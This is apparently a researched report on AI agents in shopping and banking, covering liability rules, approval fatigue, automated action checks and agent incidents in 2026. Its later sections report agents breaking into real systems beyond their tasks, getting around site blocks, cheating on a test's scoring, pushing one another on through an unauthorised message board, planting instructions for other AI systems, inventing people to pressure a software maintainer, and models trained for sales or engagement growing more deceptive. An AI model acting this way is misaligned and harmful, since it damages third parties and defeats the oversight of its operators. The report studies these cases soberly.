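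Advertising gives Amazon another reason to keep agents out, because sellers pay for prominent places on its pages. Perplexity's lawyers wrote in a court filing that "AI agents don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" (quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026)). Amazon denied that this was its concern and said its reputation would suffer if customers missed cheaper products, faster delivery and recommendations.

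The two explanations are hard to separate because they depend on the same behaviour. A customer who bypasses Amazon's pages misses both the useful suggestions and the paid ones. The Business Times expects Amazon to lose little business from the block for now, since people mostly use agents to research products. If people start buying through agents, though, the agents could choose other shops, and Amazon would lose sales as well as advertising. Amazon also sells its own automated shopping tools, so it gains if customers use those instead of Muse.

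Amazon's security concerns may still be valid. But if they were its only reason, it could publish a security standard and admit every agent that met it. Instead, it claims the right to choose which agents to admit. Amazon says it is negotiating with other AI companies, which is consistent with wanting either safer agents or better commercial terms.

### The banks restrict agents

The banks acted within about a week of one another in October 2026. A legal update in the National Law Review sets out what each did:

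| Institution | May an outside agent log in and move money? | What else did it say? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | Agents can read data such as balances through approved services; no date for wider access |
| Citigroup | No | Limited read-only access through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | No | It is developing connections that share information without letting agents move money |
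| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk | The bank can limit or end an agent's access at any time |

Read-only access works through "open banking" companies such as Plaid, which pass account data to other services with the customer's consent. An agent with this access could detect that a customer has too much money in a low-interest account and recommend moving it, but the customer would have to make the transfer.

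Banks have good reasons to distrust an agent that uses a customer's password. They cannot tell it from the customer, so it has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. Banks already offer people a safer way to share an account. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (version of 21 May 2026), a customer can appoint another person as a delegate with their own username, restrict some users to viewing the account, and withdraw access later.

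Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, cited "rogue agents" to justify his bank's decision, but his remark is weak evidence that agents had already caused losses. Press reports said agents had exceeded their instructions inside customers' accounts, but these reports relied on unnamed sources and did not confirm that any customer had lost money. The National Law Review says banks' concerns include agents that overspend or change who receives a payment. It also reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, which is not the same as publicly ruling that they are lawful or necessary.

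Schwab's chief executive gave one of the few figures, saying that the firm blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week. That is a tiny number for one of America's largest brokers. If other firms saw similar numbers, they were acting mainly on what they expected agents to do later.

### What the banks could lose

Banks profit when customers leave money in accounts that pay almost no interest, because the bank can lend the money at a much higher rate. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move household savings from current accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%.

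A customer with $10,000 in such a current account earns $10 a year. At 4% it would earn $400, or $390 more. If the customer moved the money, the bank would have to replace it with money that costs more, or lend less. If the replacement cost 4%, the bank would lose the same $390 a year.

The National Law Review cites an estimate that agents could cost banks $47 billion a year in this way. If banks lose $390 for each $10,000 moved, customers would have to move about $1.2 trillion to cause that loss, equivalent to 120 million transfers of $10,000. The estimate is a forecast for a time when agents are common, and Schwab has reported only a few attempts.

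Customers can already move their savings without an agent, but many never get round to it. Abbott, a consultant at Accenture, argues in *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income* that agents could end this inertia, because a customer would only have to ask once.

Read-only access preserves part of the inertia, because the customer must still log in and make the transfer.

The same rule protects customers from an agent that misdirects their money, so the banks' main motive is unclear from the rule alone. Their next steps may make it clearer. A bank concerned mainly about security could let agents move money through a separate channel, with spending limits and a record of each action. If its main concern were deposits, it would have reason to delay such a channel, charge for it or reserve it for its own agent. Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, and several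 of the banks are building agent tools.

Federal rules have not settled who decides where an agent may act. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance, required banks to share account data with services that customers authorise, and barred them from charging for it. A court blocked enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for government review in August 2026. The open questions include whether banks may charge for the data and who counts as a customer's authorised representative.

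### Who pays for an unintended payment

The new bank terms also determine who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor the agent. Under JPMorgan's terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. JPMorgan forbids outside agents from logging in, and this term protects the bank if one gets through.

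Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human delegates. Its May agreement made customers responsible for a delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. But a customer can ask a human delegate to explain a payment, or stop trusting one who has been careless, while an agent may make an error that its user had no way to anticipate.

Banks cannot use these contracts to remove customers' protection under Regulation E, the main federal rule on consumers' electronic payments. The rule generally caps a customer's loss at $50 if someone uses a stolen card or password and the customer reports the theft within two business days. However, if the customer gave someone the password, that person's payments normally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

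This rule is much older than AI agents. Lawyers could argue that the agent is merely the customer's tool, as Smith held under the anti-hacking law, or that the customer gave the password to the provider. Either argument would usually leave the customer with the loss. Some likely results for an American consumer are:

| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss first |
|---|---|
| A thief steals a bank password and sends money | Mainly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly |
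| An agent with the customer's password pays the wrong person | The customer, unless the recipient returns the money |
| An agent buys the wrong product by card | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
| A fraudster hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them | Unsettled: the customer did not intend the payment, but did give the agent access |

In the third case, the agent makes a mistake without any fraud or security failure. Thubron reports in *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent* that when OpenAI released its Atlas browser in 2025, the company's head of information security warned that the agent might try to buy the wrong product or fail to check with the user before an important action. A card company may help a customer who never received a parcel, but it has less reason to refund a customer who received what the agent ordered,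 even if it was the wrong product.

The customer could try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but would probably have to show that the provider was at fault or had broken a promise, which is a lot of trouble for a $200 purchase. Smith noted that there was little or no case law on who is responsible for an agent's actions. According to the National Law Review, regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

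### Why the provider may take less care

If users pay for an agent's mistakes, its provider has less reason to prevent them. Suppose a million people each make 50 payments a year through an agent, each for $200, and one payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong place and cannot be recovered. Users lose $10 million a year. The provider could halve the errors by spending $3 million a year on better checks, which would save users $5 million a year.

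| Share of the losses the provider pays | What it saves with better checks | Its result after paying for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $3 million worse off |
| Half | $2.5 million | $0.5 million worse off |
| All | $5 million | $2 million better off |

The checks are worth their cost to users and the provider combined, but the provider itself gains only if it would otherwise pay more than 60% of the losses.

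The provider could still decide to pay for the checks to protect its reputation. They would prevent 25,000 mistaken payments. If half of those mistakes would each have led a different user to cancel a $20 monthly subscription, preventing them would preserve $3 million in annual revenue, enough to pay for the checks. This incentive is weaker if users cannot easily switch providers or do not notice the error. In any one year, about 95% of users would have little reason to leave because they would suffer no mistaken payment.

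One argument for leaving some of the loss with users is that if banks or providers refunded every mistake, a customer could give a careless agent access to all their savings at little risk. Users can choose which agent to trust, how much money it can access and whether it must ask before paying, but unlike the provider, they cannot inspect its training or test it on thousands of payments. If they bear the whole loss, their main protection is to check what the agent is about to do.

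## Why do people stop checking what their agents do?

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always for something harmless, and many users start approving requests without looking. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Inattention is part of the cause, but users may also reasonably decide that a check isn't worth their time.

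### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The problem is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft, where machines had taken over routine work and people watched for faults. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at this job and that automation takes away the practice that would make them better at it.

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

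Skills also fade without use. An operator who has only been watching a plant has to take over when something unusual goes wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. That operator also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing, which manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get. A programmer who hasn't followed an agent's first 59 commands is in a similar position when it asks for approval of the sixtieth.

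Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to judge whether it is doing the job well. As the machine improves, its supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely require anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

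Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, judged these problems still unresolved and credited Bainbridge with foreseeing concerns that later led to accidents. Some early users of coding agents have similar worries. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. Staff worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. The study did not test their skills.

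People can still be useful supervisors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the tendency to treat variation in human performance as a fault to remove, and argues that safety measures depend on that variation. A tired reviewer who misses a dangerous command might still notice that a polite, correctly spelled email would offend a particular customer.

### From approving steps to watching the work

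Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how programmers change their supervision as they get used to an agent. It examined Claude Code, which at that time asked before each action unless the user changed the settings. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, people used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

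Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. The second approach is sensible for work that is easy to undo, but it offers less protection when a single action does the damage, because the interruption may come too late.

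The interruptions are also weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have trusted agents more from the start.

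Anthropic found that, among agents other companies build on its models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. People check less of the complex work because nobody can realistically approve every step of a job with thousands of steps.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But this helps only if the agent recognises when it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

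### A test with planted commands

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, but only 61% of the plans the agent presented for a whole job. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

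An approval rate of 97% does not prove carelessness. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests. The lower approval rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because people may reject a safe plan when they prefer a different design. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to insert a dangerous request and see whether users approve it.

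Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

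People would probably do better in real work than they did in this artificial setting. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and a programmer who did might have read more carefully. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the people who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the fall. But even if people were three times as successful with their own work, they would stop about 41% of dangerous commands, less than half the automated rate.

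Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to give to more users. A check that refused every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% figure means little unless we know how often the check blocks harmless work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto, a company that uses the check, found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions. The check therefore doesn't refuse everything, but this figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistaken.

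Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions from May and June. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm. The sessions were not randomly assigned, so differences in the work could explain part of the gap.

The number of prompts is only one reason people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without prompts, sometimes to avoid hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. It might name a script without showing what the script would do to the user's files.

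Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review to meet a deadline. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and that showing people a request does not ensure they understand it.

### Bad approvals without fatigue

People approve things they didn't ask for even when prompts are few and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with a personal agent. The agent proposed 18 actions, each described on screen in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

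The experiment compared three ways of giving permission:

| How people gave permission | What happened to the seven excessive actions |
|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | They blocked 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and asked the person about the rest | The model flagged all seven, but people approved 46% |
| They set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance for four kinds of action | They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about |

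People who set rules in advance had the weakest protection. Choosing "ask", the seemingly cautious option between "allow" and "never", only postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. The experiment also put no real money or data at risk. The last participants to join were all placed in the group that set rules, but the results were similar without them. The experiment still shows a weakness in systems that flag doubtful actions but let a person decide, because the flag doesn't prevent an action that the person approves.

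Yan suggests that an agent could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. But *Let the Agent Do It?* says that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of trust. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals could conclude that the user is happy with almost anything.

Reviewing a plan takes more thought than approving a command, but people may still adopt the agent's judgement. In an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four decisions about method, each with two reasonable answers. The researchers secretly instructed each agent to argue for one answer, chosen at random.

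The analysts picked the agent's favoured answer 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments to explain at least one decision, but only 15% explicitly credited the agent.

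Both answers were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake here. The agents also influenced the final recommendation less than the choice of method, and the experiment covered only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* points out. But a reviewer who adopts the agent's reasoning is less likely to catch a mistake in it. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are engaged but not that they judge independently.

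### When is a check worth the time?

For the person doing it, a check pays if

chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss to the checker > cost of checking

Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause a $500 loss, and the user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test. Checking an action then saves the user an average of 7 cents. If the check takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs 17 cents. The user loses about 10 cents per check, so it makes financial sense to stop checking. Ten seconds is short for a careful check, but participants in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action spent only about eight seconds on each prompt.

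The result changes if an error also hurts other people, such as customers whose records the agent deletes. If their losses bring the total to $5,000, the check is worth 68 cents, or four times its cost. But the user still receives only 7 cents of that benefit.

| Chance of catching a harmful action | Gain to a user who would lose $500 | Gain to everyone if the total loss is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
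| 17%, early in a session | 8.5 cents | 85 cents |
| 13.6%, on average | 7 cents | 68 cents |
| 5%, after 50 prompts | 2.5 cents | 25 cents |

In this example, checking costs the user more than it saves them at every stage of the session, though it is always worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted. The user would have to catch a third of harmful actions to break even. The same externality makes it profitable for a firm to drop review when others bear most of the losses.

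Experience gives people little reason to keep checking. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would face a harmful action about every ten working days but catch one about every 15 weeks, approving thousands of harmless requests between catches. If an action they missed harmed someone else, they might never find out.

Each check saves far more money if the agent asks only about risky actions. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If the agent asked only about those eight in 1,000 actions, and they included every harmful action in the example, each check would save the user an average of $8.50. The user would probably also read a prompt more carefully if it appeared only once a day. But something has to identify those eight actions reliably, or a harmful action may go ahead without a prompt.

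### Letting a machine approve the actions

Providers have responded by having AI systems approve actions on the user's behalf. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced an option in Codex that uses a separate agent to approve or refuse certain actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this option as a safer default. Anthropic had released its own version, auto mode, as an early preview in March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

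On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps, which many people use for tasks other than programming. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default for Claude Code in the terminal and in a popular code editor, and says that a second model "reviews actions instead of you".

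The automated check looks much safer than a check by a tired person. A quarter of sessions already started with prompts off, so many users would realistically have had no check otherwise.

Keeping a person as a second reviewer would add little for routine commands. In Anthropic's test, the automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and people had stopped only six of those. With the example's figures, adding human approval to the automated check would be worth about 3 cents per action even if the total loss were $5,000, and it would be worth 17 cents only if the loss were more than about $29,000. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits Anthropic's advice that users still review high-risk changes themselves, such as those to critical infrastructure (Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026)).

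Some users already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and verifies each step by hand when he works on live systems. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Evan Magnussen, who manages engineers at the healthcare company Garner Health, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. These examples show that users can be careful, but Anthropic chose these satisfied customers for its own website, so they aren't evidence of what most users will do.

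Automated approval also moves the decision to allow an action from the user to a system that the provider runs. The provider sets the standard for what is too dangerous and can change it for millions of people at once. Users can still add their own rules or return to manual approval, but many will never open the settings. Jeroen Vonk, a developer who had chosen auto mode months earlier, writes that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it" (Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*).

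The provider and the user have partly different interests. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. Anthropic also found that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, though those customers may have been more productive anyway. Longer runs mean more use of a service that Anthropic sells, so it has a commercial reason to avoid a check that interrupts too often. It also has a strong reason to prevent disasters, and its published results do not suggest that it weakened the check to increase sales. But most users cannot judge whether the balance between fewer interruptions and safety is right for them.

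A check that looks for destructive actions may miss other ways an agent fails its user. For example, it might not flag a shopping agent that buys a $230 vacuum cleaner when an equally good one costs $200. If the agent's provider earns a commission on the sale, it has little reason to build a check that would stop the sale.

The effect of automated approval on total harm depends partly on how much more people let agents do. In the test, people missed 910 dangerous commands and the automated check missed 116. At those rates, an agent with the automated check would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for the same number to get through. Agents with the automated check went nine times as long between interruptions, which suggests that unsupervised work could increase a lot, though dangerous actions might not increase in proportion.

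For routine, reversible work, the evidence favours the automated check, because the human review it replaces was mostly a formality. The case is weaker for payments, messages and changes to live systems, where errors do more harm and the user may have information that the checking model lacks. Someone who leaves those decisions to the default may still be held responsible for the result. Under the new bank terms, for instance, a customer is responsible for a payment even if the provider's model approved it.

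In February, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its later test supports that argument, since people could comply with a legal requirement by clicking without reading. Anthropic would instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. This standard also becomes harder to meet as agents run for longer. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. He had three pull requests to review in the morning, but if he was asleep, he could not have interrupted the agent while it worked.

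## Have agents gone beyond their instructions, and does the pursuit of profit make it worse?

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. Most of these incidents happened in tests with weaker safeguards than commercial products have, and the agents were usually trying to finish an assigned task. The evidence that pursuing profit makes agents less honest comes almost entirely from simulations.

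### Four reasons an agent may overstep

An agent can exceed its instructions for four different reasons. Each could affect an agent that someone has asked to find a cheaper electricity contract:

- Misunderstanding: the user writes "cancel the old contract", and the agent cancels the broadband.
- Excess zeal: a supplier's website refuses to show the agent its prices, and the agent gets around the block because it needs them for the comparison.
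- Manipulation: a comparison site contains hidden text telling AI agents to pick a particular supplier, and the agent obeys. Engineers call this prompt injection.
- A goal of the agent's own: the agent sets aside some of the user's money to keep itself running, which does nothing for the task.

Clearer wording might have saved the broadband contract, but it would have done little to restrain the overzealous agent, which understood the request. An agent with its own goal would be the most dangerous, because it would have a reason to resist correction.

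An agent's actions alone may not reveal why it took them. An agent that pays the wrong company may have misread the request or followed hidden text. Investigators therefore also read the reasoning a model produces before it acts, although this reasoning does not always include everything that influenced the model.

### The main incidents of 2026

The table below draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data.

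| Case | What the agents had to do | What they reached | Who noticed | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Solve security puzzles in an isolated test | OpenAI's research systems, dozens of Hugging Face servers and some private data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, within a week; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Research public spending on medicine | Non-public files on a health statistics site; OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records | OpenAI, in an August review | Nearly three months to tell the government, then two weeks to tell the public |
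| Anthropic's tests, from January | Find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network | Real organisations' systems, including several hundred rows of one company's data | Anthropic, in reviews in July and August | About three months for the April case; longer for one in January |
| AISI's tests, July | Solve a security challenge with internet access | Real people and a public software project | AISI's security team | About a week |

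Only Hugging Face noticed a break-in before the organisation running the agents did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it could initially reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as its four. Other organisations may have had incidents that nobody has looked for.

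Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this activity was.

In the Medicare case, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email a public address for security tips. Australian staff took almost 36 hours to start dealing with the email, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government's investigation would also examine why its own systems missed the breach,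 according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Excess zeal

Much of what investigators found can be explained by agents trying too hard to complete their tasks. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents had to find weaknesses in practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents searched other companies' systems for solutions instead of giving up.

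*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to work separately. Most already had the right answers through cheating, but they kept going because they expected the scoring software to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

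Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). An agent with no hostile aim can still do serious damage if it treats other people's systems as a means to finish its task.

The Medicare breach began with a more ordinary request for research on public spending. When the site blocked the agent from some information, the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy called the impact "relatively minor".

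AISI ran its challenge 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions were part of a single line of activity and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

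In the most serious AISI case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules, but this cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

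### Misunderstanding and biased reasoning

Anthropic's incidents first looked like misunderstandings. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The testing firm Irregular had built the environments, and a similar mistake there let OpenAI's models reach the internet too, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

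In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, but it revised that view after a longer investigation. Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

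Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The company also acknowledges that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Misunderstanding remains a better explanation for Opus 4.7. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

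### Manipulation and goals of the model's own

Agents also influenced one another. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because its plan involved unauthorised harm to a real system. Another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some other agents read the message board and refused to take part. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and obey them.

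Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their tasks, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. The closest to an exception was the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents stopped working on their own puzzles and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group. This was probably excess zeal, but it resembles Carlsmith's concern that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system could start gathering it without valuing it for its own sake.

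### What the tests say about everyday products

The tests made overstepping more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI had left safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and most of the tasks involved attacking something. Faulty test environments gave some agents internet access they were not supposed to have, or tasks they could not complete within the rules.

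OpenAI later repeated a version of its test with the standing instructions and scaffold from ordinary ChatGPT. In that setup, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring, but a small rate can still matter in a popular product. Suppose safeguards reduce how often an agent oversteps from one in 100 difficult tasks to one in 10,000. A service handling a million such tasks a day would still have 100 incidents a day.

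Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The Medicare case weakens that argument, because the agent's task was harmless research. But that agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so the case does not show that a customer's agent would have done the same.

The rarity of incidents in past tests is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when the company built a test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Incidents may have been rare in the reviewed runs mainly because few of them gave a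 model a task it could solve only by going outside the permitted area.

Safeguards would have caught many of these actions. Anthropic found that the cyberattack filters in its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of its main incidents, while the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

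Agents have sometimes overstepped their instructions outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against a user's intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents and believes most of those occurred in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent also tried to deceive. None took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The list cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's safety documents supplied 21 of the 24 public cases.

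The known cases from shops are more mundane. Futurism describes an experiment in which an agent was given $1,000 to start running a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and its spending ruined the business. Distill Intelligence, a news-tracking site, reports that another agent, Mona, ran a physical shop and took in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, but lost money on an event it held for exposure. These look like errors of judgement, and the owners bore the losses. The reports of agents mishandling users' files are closer to everyday use, while the reports of agents exceeding their instructions in bank accounts remain unconfirmed.

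### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test. A company could instead train a model to make sales, and the model might learn that misleading people helps it sell more.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this idea by training language models to win over simulated audiences. The models gained an advantage at the expense of good behaviour.

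| Setting | What the models gained | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The percentages are changes relative to the level before training, so they do not show how common deception was. If 10 in 100 sales messages were deceptive before training, a 14% rise would bring the number to 11.4. If 2 in 100 social media posts were false, a 188.6% rise would bring the number to almost 6. The increase in sales deception was therefore modest, while disinformation on social media nearly tripled. Populist rhetoric is not necessarily dishonest, so its increase is a weaker sign of harm.

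Models can learn to deceive without anyone asking them to. If an exaggerated claim wins more customers, training makes similar claims more likely. The harmful behaviour appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful, so a company could not rely on adding "be honest" to the prompt.

The comparison of models before and after training is good evidence that competition can cause deception. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in real markets, where customers can return goods and rivals or regulators can challenge false claims.

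### Profit as an instruction

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studies how models behave when given a business to run. In its simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The agent is assigned to pursue profit, whereas El and Zou trained models for competitive success.

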